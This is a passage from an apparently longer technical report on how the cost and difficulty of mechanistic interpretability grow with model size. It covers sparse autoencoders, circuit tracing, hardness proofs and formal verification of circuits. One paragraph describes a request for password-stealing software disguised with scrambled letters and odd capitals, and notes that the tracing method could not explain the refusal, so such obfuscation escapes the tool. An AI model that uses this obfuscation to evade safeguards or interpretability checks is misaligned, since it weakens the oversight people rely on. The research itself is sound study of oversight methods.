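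The connections between neurons are also hard to read. A researcher can estimate how one neuron affects a later one by comparing the vector that the earlier neuron adds with the vector that the later one responds to. The more closely the two vectors align, the stronger the connection. But hundreds of thousands of neurons share a few thousand dimensions, so almost no two vectors are at exactly right angles. A neuron for sonnets will have some connection to a neuron for diesel engines, even if no text ever activates both. Llama-3.1-8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, more than ten times its number of weights.

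Researchers call the useless or harmful connections interference weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that these weights can make a network's computation hard to read even if every part has a clear meaning, because a large weight can appear to have a role that it doesn't have. Anthropic researchers had already seen that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study such connections in detail, and scored each connection by how much it changes the model's output and whether it helps or harms the predictions. If this worked on large models, researchers could delete the interference and see the real circuits. But a connection that looks useless on ordinary text could matter on the unusual text that safety researchers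 worry about.

Explaining what a model does with one piece of text is much easier than explaining it completely, which would mean covering every text the model might receive. For any one text, most neurons are inactive or barely active, and methods like Arora and colleagues' can pick out the few hundred that matter for one choice. This is enough for many investigations. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons can detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained for the purpose.

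Knowledge, too, usually depends on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they generally had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons did represent related concepts, so a person can see why each one contributes. But the person still has to work out how the contributions combine, which can be the slowest part of the job even in a tiny network, as it was for modular addition.

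## How compute, storage and complexity grow with model size

The modular addition network has about 227,000 weights, and researchers still took years to explain it. Nobody can go through a model with billions of weights by hand, so people rely on tools such as learned dictionaries. They collect the model's activations, train the dictionary, trace how its features interact on each text they study, and check their descriptions of the features. As models get larger, the work and compute these steps require grow at very different rates. Training a useful dictionary takes little compute compared with training the model it describes, but a nearly complete one may require more than is available.

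### The first dictionaries for commercial models

Early sparse autoencoders were mostly small and were applied to small models, and a major worry was that the method would not work on commercial models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by training three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each was trained on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The team chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

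Most features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead features was about 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million working features out of 34 million. Amodei's figure of more than 30 million features for this model therefore seems to include the dead ones. If the model has a billion concepts, as he guessed, the largest dictionary covered closer to 1% of them than 3%. Anthropic did not publish the model's size or the units on some of its plots, so outsiders can't work out what resources the dictionaries required.

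Two weeks later, OpenAI published a similar study of GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, again at one point in the model. They replaced the penalty on feature strengths with a simpler rule that keeps the k strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. To keep features from dying, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. Without such measures up to 90% of features died, but in the 16-million-feature dictionary only 7% did.

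Gao and colleagues' results also show that a common measure of accuracy can make an autoencoder look better than it is. By that measure, their autoencoder preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But the baseline is a version of GPT-4 whose activations at that point are all zero, which even a poor reconstruction beats easily. Gao and colleagues preferred to express the lost performance in terms of training compute. With the autoencoder in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

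### How quickly the error falls

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes and fitted a formula to the results. Let n be the number of features in the dictionary and k the number active on each token. L is the reconstruction error, on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 1. For GPT-4 they found

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

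The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on n at all. With 32 active features per token, the formula simplifies to

L ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

For 16 million features, this gives a total error of 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Halving the 0.10 term would take about 70 times as many features, or more than a billion, and would lower the total error only to 0.25.

Training compute rises faster than the number of features. Templeton and colleagues explain that it is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed to finish training a GPT-4 autoencoder grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features, so total compute grows roughly as n^1.65. Seventy times as many features would therefore need about 1,100 times the compute. This estimate may be too low, because Gao and colleagues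 point out that the number of tokens can't keep growing so slowly, or each feature would eventually see almost no text to learn from.

Allowing more active features per token helps somewhat. With 128, the constant part of the error would fall to 0.18, and halving the first part would take about 23 times as many features in total. But anyone reading the result would have to consider four times as many features on every token.

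The constant part surprised the team, who had not been sure there would be one. They suggest that it may come from other kinds of structure in the activations or, in the extreme case, from plain noise. Leaving out noise might do little harm. But if the remainder is structure that this kind of dictionary can't represent, more computing power won't recover it, and a full account of the model would need a different method.

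In a series of models built like GPT-4, the larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and adding features reduced their error more slowly. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimated that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. If the computing power needed kept growing as n^1.65, a dictionary of a billion features would take about 900 times as much as the 16-million-feature one, and a trillion features about 80 million times as much. Nobody has tested the trend nearly that far, and better methods could change it. Gao and colleagues hoped to divide the autoencoder into experts, so that each token would use only part of it.

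Much of this compute goes to learning rare concepts, because an autoencoder can learn a feature only from text in which its concept appears. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 40 times in the training run for the GPT-4 autoencoder. Safety researchers may care most about these concepts, but they have little reason to expect the autoencoder to learn features for them.

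These studies are more than two years old. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still listed incomplete dictionaries, reconstruction errors and heavy computing needs as open problems. Much of the work since those studies has used its computing power to cover more layers instead of building a single very large dictionary.

### Circuit tracing, step by step

A dictionary for one layer shows what a model represents there, but not how the model computed it or what it does with it next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with all the MLP layers together, in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in a small research model with 18 layers. Their method has six steps:

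1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives, while a transcoder receives an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features describe a computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The dictionaries had between 300,000 and 10 million features for the small model and up to 30 million for Haiku.
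2. They use the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLPs' outputs. This produces a replacement model, a copy of the network with more readable approximations in place of some parts. The attention layers stay as they were.
3. For each prompt, they build a more exact local version. They fix the attention at the values it had in the original model, and add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token. The local version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
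4. They draw a graph of the computation. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the likely outputs and the errors they added back. The strength of the edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. Adding up all the edges into a feature gives its total input.
5. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. It leaves only about one edge in 500.
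6. A person reads what remains, groups features that play the same role, and tests the explanation by changing those features in the original model.

The third step is necessary because the plain replacement model is not accurate enough. With the largest dictionary, the small model's replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time. That test left out the easiest tokens, using only those the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The local version matches the original perfectly by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. That evidence has to come from the experiments in the last step.

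The larger model was also harder to approximate. The best transcoder for the 18-layer model used 88 features per token and had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features in total and used 235 per token, but its error was 21.7%.

Graphs grow quickly with the length of the text. At 235 features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 active features, which form up to 2.8 million pairs. A prompt ten times as long has a hundred times as many pairs. One backward pass through the model finds all the edges into a feature, so the computer doesn't have to examine every pair separately. For long prompts, researchers can limit tracing to the most influential features. A person still has to read the graph, which often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning.

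Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of pruning on a prompt that asks for an acronym. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from errors or deleted nodes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The first few dozen nodes account for most of what the method can explain, and each further gain takes many more nodes. This fits the DeepMind team's description of a readable core and a long, messy tail.

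### Even addition becomes complicated

A general-purpose model can use a complex process even for simple addition. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features computes that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5, while another estimates that the answer is around 92. Together they favour 95. When researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. The explanation was less exact when they suppressed the 9, which should have given 92 by the same reasoning but gave 91.

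Across all sums of two numbers below 100, the team found 2,931 prominent features in the small 18-layer model, whereas five circles explained nearly everything in the modular addition network. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since many of those features could be parts of a simpler pattern. Ameisen and colleagues note that other researchers have found evidence of a clock-like method in language models' arithmetic too. But someone would still have to discover that pattern, and most of what a language model does is much less orderly than arithmetic.

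The team made many mistakes when they first labelled features from examples of text, even for sums, where they could check each feature against all 10,000 possible questions. One feature that they took for "the sum ends in 5" responded only to a 6 and a 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusing requests, which differ in dozens of subtle ways.

### The cost of tracing an open model

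Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much compute it would take to train a cross-layer transcoder for two of Google's open-weight models.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Arithmetic operations | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| H100 hours | 210 | 3,844 |

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the smaller transcoder would cost about $630 to train and the larger about $11,500, which many university groups could afford. Google trained the two models on about 2 trillion and 8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training each transcoder takes 1% to 2% of the compute used to train its model. Researchers can then use the trained transcoder on as many prompts as they like.

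The larger model has roughly four times as many weights as the smaller one, but its transcoder takes 18 times as much compute to train. It needs more features and more training text, its vectors are longer, and each feature stores a separate output for every later layer. By the same rule, the smaller model's transcoder has about 63 billion weights, roughly 25 times as many as the model itself, and the larger model's has about 380 billion, roughly 40 times as many.

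The compute needed to train the models themselves rose almost as steeply, so the transcoders' share stayed small. That is encouraging for anyone worried that interpretability will fall further behind as models grow. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the team chose the dictionary sizes without requiring a fixed accuracy. Haiku's results suggest that the larger model's share would be higher if the error were held constant.

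Only a few hundred of a transcoder's features are active on a token, but the usual software does the arithmetic for all of them. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that skipping the inactive features could in principle reduce the number of operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or about 21 for Gemma 2 9B. A separate transcoder for each layer has fewer weights per feature but needs more features to perform as well, and the team found that the cross-layer version was at least as good at the same cost.

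Storage can be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The team saves activations to disk before training, which makes them easier to shuffle, and transcoders trained on unshuffled data were significantly worse. For Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, saving the input and output of every MLP for 3 billion tokens takes about 1.8 petabytes (1.8 million gigabytes) at two bytes per number. Researchers can delete the files afterwards, but they need enough disk space to hold them and a network fast enough to move them.

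Covering a model thoroughly takes even more compute and storage. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, is a public collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. To make it, the company stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used roughly 15% as much compute as it took to train Gemma 2 9B. The company stored about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, which was released in December 2025 and covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights. Anyone can download these collections, so other researchers don't have to repeat the work.

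### What a larger dictionary does not fix

Adding features reduces reconstruction error but increases feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the situations in which the model says "during". People therefore have to group features by hand, and the right grouping can differ between prompts.

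Larger dictionaries also did not copy the model's mechanisms more faithfully. The team changed features in the local replacement model, made the same changes in the original, and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged over further layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test. A transcoder can learn to produce the right outputs in a different way from the network it imitates. For instance, the original may pass a fact through a chain of similar features in successive layers, while the cross-layer transcoder does it in one step. The resulting graph is easier to read but may misrepresent how the original works.

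The method's graphs don't explain attention at all. In one example, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature was active on option B, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. That information travelled through the attention layers, which the method holds fixed. Explaining why a head attends from one position to another means considering pairs of features, one at each position, so the number of possible explanations grows with the square of the number of features.

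The method also fails on some of the text that matters most for safety. The team gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled letters and odd capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the team could not trace what triggered the refusal. The transcoder, trained on ordinary text, could not reconstruct the model's computation on these words. A larger dictionary might help if its training text included many such attacks, but attackers can keep inventing new ones.

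Checking the descriptions takes computing power too. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Describing it as a feature that responds to every "stop" can still score well, because that description predicts all the cases in which the feature is active. Catching the mistake requires testing the description on text where the feature should be inactive. Gao and colleagues found that this took an extremely large amount of computing power with GPT-4 as the judge, so they used a much less demanding program that recognises only simple patterns of words. AI models have become far better judges since then, but larger dictionaries have more features to check, and narrower features make this mistake more common.

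### How many neurons a token needs

Researchers who can read a model's neurons directly, as Cammarata recommends, don't have to train or store a dictionary, but they still have to deal with every neuron that matters. In November 2026, inneratom-ai measured how the number of neurons that matter grows across 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Six were mixture-of-experts models, like the one the Goodfire team tested. The other 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole network.

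The group adapted the test that Tigges and colleagues had run on that model to find the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Model size | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
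|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights (100×) | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion (23×) | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion (7×) | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion (4×) | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In all four families, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the model, so researchers who only had to list those neurons could keep up as models got larger. But the number of possible connections between them grew faster than the model in Gemma 3, where 14,000 neurons form about 98 million pairs and 286,000 form about 41 billion. That is more than 400 times as many pairs in a model only 100 times as large. Most of those pairs will have no useful connection, but researchers have to find out which ones do.

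Factors other than size also matter. The smallest Granite model, with 2 billion weights, needs more neurons per token than the largest OLMo model, with 7 billion. The test may also be stricter for larger models, since the same 2.9% rise in loss probably undoes more training when the loss is already low. Some of the increase with size could therefore come from the stricter test rather than from real complexity.

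The mixture-of-experts results warrant more caution because the router's sorting can make an expert's neurons look more selective than they are. The group also found that a larger mixture-of-experts Granite model needed more neurons than a smaller one, mostly because it has more layers. Since mixture-of-experts designs let developers add weights without using them all on every token, the trend in dense models may not predict how the number of neurons needed grows in the largest systems.

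The feature counts for dictionaries and the neuron counts come from very different standards of accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable. Haiku's transcoder used 235 features per token, while the largest Gemma model needs 286,000 neurons. Those neurons keep the model's predictions almost intact, whereas the small research model's replacement disagreed with the original on half the test tokens. Investigating a single decision also rarely takes that many neurons. Arora and colleagues' circuit for verb agreement, for example, has about 200. The larger count matters for explaining everything the model does with a piece of text.

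### Making a model readable during training

All these methods explain an already trained model. Developers could instead change the training so that the model needs less explanation.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are a drastic version of this idea. Training forces most weights to exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections for a person to follow. Leo Gao's small circuits came from such models. But modern chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros, so a sparse network wastes much of their computing power. Gao and the DeepMind team doubt that the approach will scale to the largest models.

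A milder approach seems to need far fewer resources. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. The team first generated hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents and merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained another model to recognise these concepts and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of text.

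During training, Steerling-8B learns to predict these labels as well as the text. A concept module sits between the last layer and the matrix that produces the scores for possible tokens. It expresses the model's final vector as a sum of concept vectors and a remainder for everything the list doesn't cover. Because the last matrix treats each part of a sum separately, the score splits exactly:

score of a token = contributions of the known concepts + contribution of the remainder

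A user can see which concepts favoured a word, and strengthen or weaken one without retraining the model. The split into concepts has no reconstruction error, because the model computes its answer from them.

To measure the concept module's effect, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary language models and diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which learn to fill in masked words, with and without the module. The largest models used about a thousand times as much computing power as the smallest. The module made the models slightly worse, but this effect did not grow with scale. It accounts for 4% of the weights in Steerling-8B and, with the same design, would account for less than 1% in the largest models. As the models grew, they also predicted concepts better and relied more on the known concepts and less on the remainder.

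Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. That shows it is a competent model. But the models differ in their data and training methods, so the controlled experiments are better evidence of the concept module's overhead. The 4% figure excludes the work of building the concept list and labelling a trillion tokens, though other developers could reuse the results.

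This approach is much more efficient than weight-sparse training, but it explains less of the model. The concept module comes after an ordinary transformer, and its exact account covers only what happens from that point on. It can show that a concept such as deception contributed to an answer, if the list includes that concept, but not how the earlier layers determined that the concept applied. The list is also short compared with the 16 million features of the GPT-4 dictionary, and a danger that nobody thought to name would end up in the remainder. Existing models don't have such a module, so a developer who wants one has to include it in the next training run.

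## What has been proved about the difficulty

The growth rates measured so far are for particular tools, and a better tool might need far less computing power. But computer scientists can sometimes prove that a problem is hard for every possible method. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved this for finding circuits. Their results apply equally to people, ordinary programs and AI agents.

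### Why exhaustive search fails

Adolfi and colleagues define a circuit as any subset of a network's neurons, together with the connections between them. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network with all the other neurons removed. The smallest sufficient circuit would be the shortest explanation of this kind.

The obvious way to find a circuit is to test every subset of neurons. Each neuron is either in or out, so a network with n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets. With 20 neurons there are 1,048,576 subsets, and a computer that tests a billion per second would finish in about a millisecond. With 300 neurons there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the same computer would need more than 10⁷³ years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more neurons in the same time. Searching only for small circuits still leaves a very large number of subsets.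 There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 10 neurons from 300, and about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 10 from the 459,000 or so in Llama-3.1-8B.

A problem with a huge number of candidate solutions can still be easy if there is a shortcut. There are more than 10⁶⁰⁰ ways to order 300 names, yet a computer can alphabetize them almost instantly because it never has to consider most of those orders. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Nobody knows such a method for any NP-hard problem. A fast method for one of them would also solve many other problems that people have worked on for decades, so nearly all computer scientists believe that none exists. The hardness results below depend on this belief or closely related ones.

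Deciding whether a group of people includes k who all know one another is an NP-hard problem. Adolfi and colleagues showed how to turn any case of this problem into a question about a network. The network has one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more, with weights chosen so that a sufficient circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons exists exactly when k people all know one another. With 10 people and 20 acquainted pairs, the network has 32 neurons, and finding three people who all know one another means finding a circuit of 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. A method that always found small circuits quickly would therefore solve the original problem quickly.

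### Which questions are hard

A second paper, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), analysed many more questions that researchers ask about networks.

| Task | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit below a certain size | Intractable | Intractable, and probably harder |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Intractable | Intractable |
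| Find a small set of neurons that, when patched from another input, produces that input's output | Intractable | Intractable |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | Intractable | Intractable |
| Find neurons that respond strongly to one set of examples and not to another | Easy | Unknown |
| Find a sufficient circuit of any size, and one neuron it cannot lose | Easy | Unknown |

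The intractable tasks remain hard in shallower networks. These results are for MLPs, but they are also relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in language models, because transformers contain MLPs.

The first task is probably harder when the circuit must work for all inputs, because even checking an answer is difficult. A researcher can check a circuit for one input by running it once and comparing the outputs, but checking it for all inputs may require searching for one on which it fails. Researchers can also translate the one-input version efficiently into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that is also NP-hard but has solvers that often work well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues showed that the version for all inputs almost certainly has no such efficient translation.

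Adolfi and colleagues ruled out several kinds of approximate answer. No fast method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of it the user chooses. Allowing a method to rely on chance, or to fail in a few cases, doesn't remove the difficulty. The theorems do not exclude a fast method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice as large as necessary. They also allow approximation only in the circuit's size, and its output must match the network's exactly. Most interpretability researchers would accept a close match, but Adolfi and colleagues leave that case to future work.

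### What a quick search finds

The last task in the table is easy because a researcher can use binary search. They list the neurons in any order and remove them from the end. The full network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so at some point removing a single neuron makes the output wrong. By halving the range with each test, the researcher can find such a point in a 300-neuron network in about nine tests. This gives them a circuit that works and one neuron that it needs, but many of the others may be unnecessary.

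A well-known 2023 method removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the network's behaviour hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such a fast method is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem and is better suited to this easy one. That would explain why the circuits it finds can include unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of how a search that removes components one at a time can keep unnecessary ones. Suppose one component produces the right answer and two others produce signals that cancel each other out. Removing either of the two alone breaks the output, so the search keeps both, although removing them together would do no harm. The search avoids this problem if adding components to a working circuit can never break it. Hadad and colleagues found a stricter definition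 of a working circuit that has this property under certain conditions.

The choice of examples also affects which circuit a method produces. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study in which one method produced markedly different circuits for the same behaviour when researchers paraphrased the prompts.

### Worst cases and trained networks

A hardness proof shows that no fast method works on every network. Adolfi and colleagues designed the networks in their proofs to encode puzzles, and training may never produce similar networks. The researchers accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often find unfaithful or oversized circuits. That evidence is ambiguous, because a poor method can also fail on an easy problem. Arora and colleagues' circuit for verb agreement, with about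 200 neurons, worked very well on new sentences. Nobody knows whether it is the smallest possible circuit, but most purposes don't require the smallest one.

Hadad and colleagues also show that an NP-hard problem can be manageable in practice. They look for small sets of components from which every working circuit must include at least one member. A working circuit therefore can't be smaller than the smallest selection that includes a member of every set. Finding that selection is NP-hard, but modern solvers often succeed. In some runs on small image networks, a circuit the team had already found matched this lower limit in size, which proved that no smaller circuit would work.

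Guaranteeing that a circuit is faithful takes much more computation. The same team compared an ordinary search, which tests circuits on sample images, with one that uses a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. They fed the same image to the network and the circuit, and used the verifier to prove that the two outputs would stay close under any slight change to the image.

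| Images | Ordinary circuits that stayed faithful | Time for ordinary search | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

All the circuits from the second search stayed faithful, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16 on CIFAR-10. So a circuit with a guarantee need not be much harder to read, though it takes thousands of times as long to find. The guarantee covers only small changes to particular images, and verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models.

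### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross and colleagues wrote compact proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy, over all possible inputs, for small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. The transformers do this by attending most to the largest number and copying it. Because attention takes a weighted average, the team could prove that a network that is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, is also right on sequences that mix them. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the number of possible values, instead of the fourth power.

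To shorten the proof further, the team took the worst case for different parts of the network separately. This can make the proof's guarantee much weaker. Suppose two parts of a network contribute 10 and 0 to the right answer's lead when the input is A, and 0 and 10 when it is B. The lead is always 10, but taking each part's worst case separately guarantees only 0 + 0 = 0, because it combines the first part's contribution on B with the second's on A. The team avoided some of this loss by moving what two parts had in common into one of them before taking the worst case.

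The last column of the table shows how many numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions are right.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Use the separate pathways | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
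| The same, without moving the common part | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the direct path from input to output, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% | 8,000 |

The last three proofs are about equally long, but their guarantees range from useful to worthless. A short proof therefore needs a good way of limiting errors. It also needs a good explanation, since among proofs that simplified attention to a single pattern, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention was close to that pattern.

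This makes proofs a strict way to compare explanations. An explanation that leaves out an important part of the computation would do badly, however plausible it sounded. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied proofs to networks that learn operations such as combining two reorderings of four objects. Its new explanation led to shorter proofs with better guarantees than earlier explanations of the same networks. Yip and colleagues also included a formal proof in their account of how neurons perform modular addition.

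### Automating the proofs

People wrote all these proofs by hand, one kind of network at a time. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build them from a crosscoder instead. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers at once. The proof moves through the network one layer at a time, using the rule

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

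where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. With made-up numbers, if K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after 20 layers is more than 10,000. The real error may be tiny, but a limit that large guarantees nothing. The method does give meaningful limits within a single MLP layer, but not yet for a whole model.

Some of the new error arises because the proof treats the strongest feature affecting a neuron as if it acted alone, when several features affect it. In an ordinary crosscoder for a small story-writing model with 33 million weights, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total effect on a neuron, on average. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with a 20% increase. Developers can therefore make the parts of an explanation easier to reason about, though this alone did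 not produce a guarantee for the full model.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' work, thinks that proofs will never be practical for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) points out that a proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, and that it is very hard to prove that they don't interact in some special way. Similarly, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, because no pattern seems to favour any digit, but proving this is extremely difficult.

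The organisation therefore wants to estimate a network's behaviour by assuming that it has no patterns beyond those already found. For the networks that pick the largest number, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. But unlike a valid proof, an estimate can be wrong if someone has overlooked a pattern.

Even good estimates are hard to produce for trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes tiny networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For one with 10 weights, researchers worked out from the weights alone that it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. They more or less fully understood another with 32 weights. For one with 432 weights, they explained 5 of its 16 neurons and used the idea to build a better network by hand, which was 99% accurate compared with 95.3% for the original.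 But they still couldn't calculate the original's accuracy from its mechanism as efficiently as by testing it on random lists, so by this standard they hadn't fully understood how it works.

Random networks are much easier to analyse. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks whose dimensions imply about 328,000 weights. Their method calculates how the average, spread and finer details of the activations change from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. In some cases it used less than a hundredth of the computation that testing random inputs needed for the same accuracy. Assuming there is no hidden pattern suits random weights, but training creates patterns that have to be found. The 432-weight network was harder to analyse than random networks hundreds of times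 its size, so the number of weights alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The Alignment Research Center still predicts, in *Competing with sampling*, that its algorithms will do substantially better on trained networks than any worst-case limits it can prove.

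## How much human labour it takes and how much AI can do

Researchers have explained parts of real language models by trial and error, even though no fast method works on every network. Until recently, people did all of this work. AI agents can now do much of it, cheaply enough to describe every neuron in a model. Checking whether the descriptions are right is harder to automate.

### What people have spent on circuits

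A team of five traced the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete the earlier sentence about Mary, John and the drink (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*). Roughly, some of the circuit's 26 attention heads detect which name appears twice, others turn attention away from that name, and a last group copies the other name. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda thought this was perhaps only the third well-understood circuit in a real model. GPT-2 small has 117 million weights, and completing such sentences is a tiny part of what it can do.

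Chinchilla is about 600 times as large. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question once it knows the answer, but not how it knows the answer. The model has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, but finding the important ones was fairly easy because the team could calculate every component's direct contribution to the scores for A, B, C and D at once. 45 components supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the right letter's score, averaged over 128 questions.

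Working out what those components do was much harder. Certain heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it. The team suspected that these heads look for something like "the third item in a list". That explanation fit their behaviour well on ordinary questions, but only partly when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. This study was the months-long project that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticised. The model's size made the components only slightly harder to locate, but interpreting them still depended on people having good ideas.

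With circuit tracing, Anthropic's researchers spent less time on each question because they did more of the work in advance. After training a transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues could often identify the key mechanisms behind a response in under ten minutes (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They usually understood the overall picture within one or two hours, though confirming it could take longer. Anthropic estimated the total at a few hours of human effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words.

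These times are for experienced users and for prompts where the method gave satisfying insight, which were about a quarter of those the team tried. If each failure also took two hours, a useful explanation would take eight hours on average. Even the successful explanations covered only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

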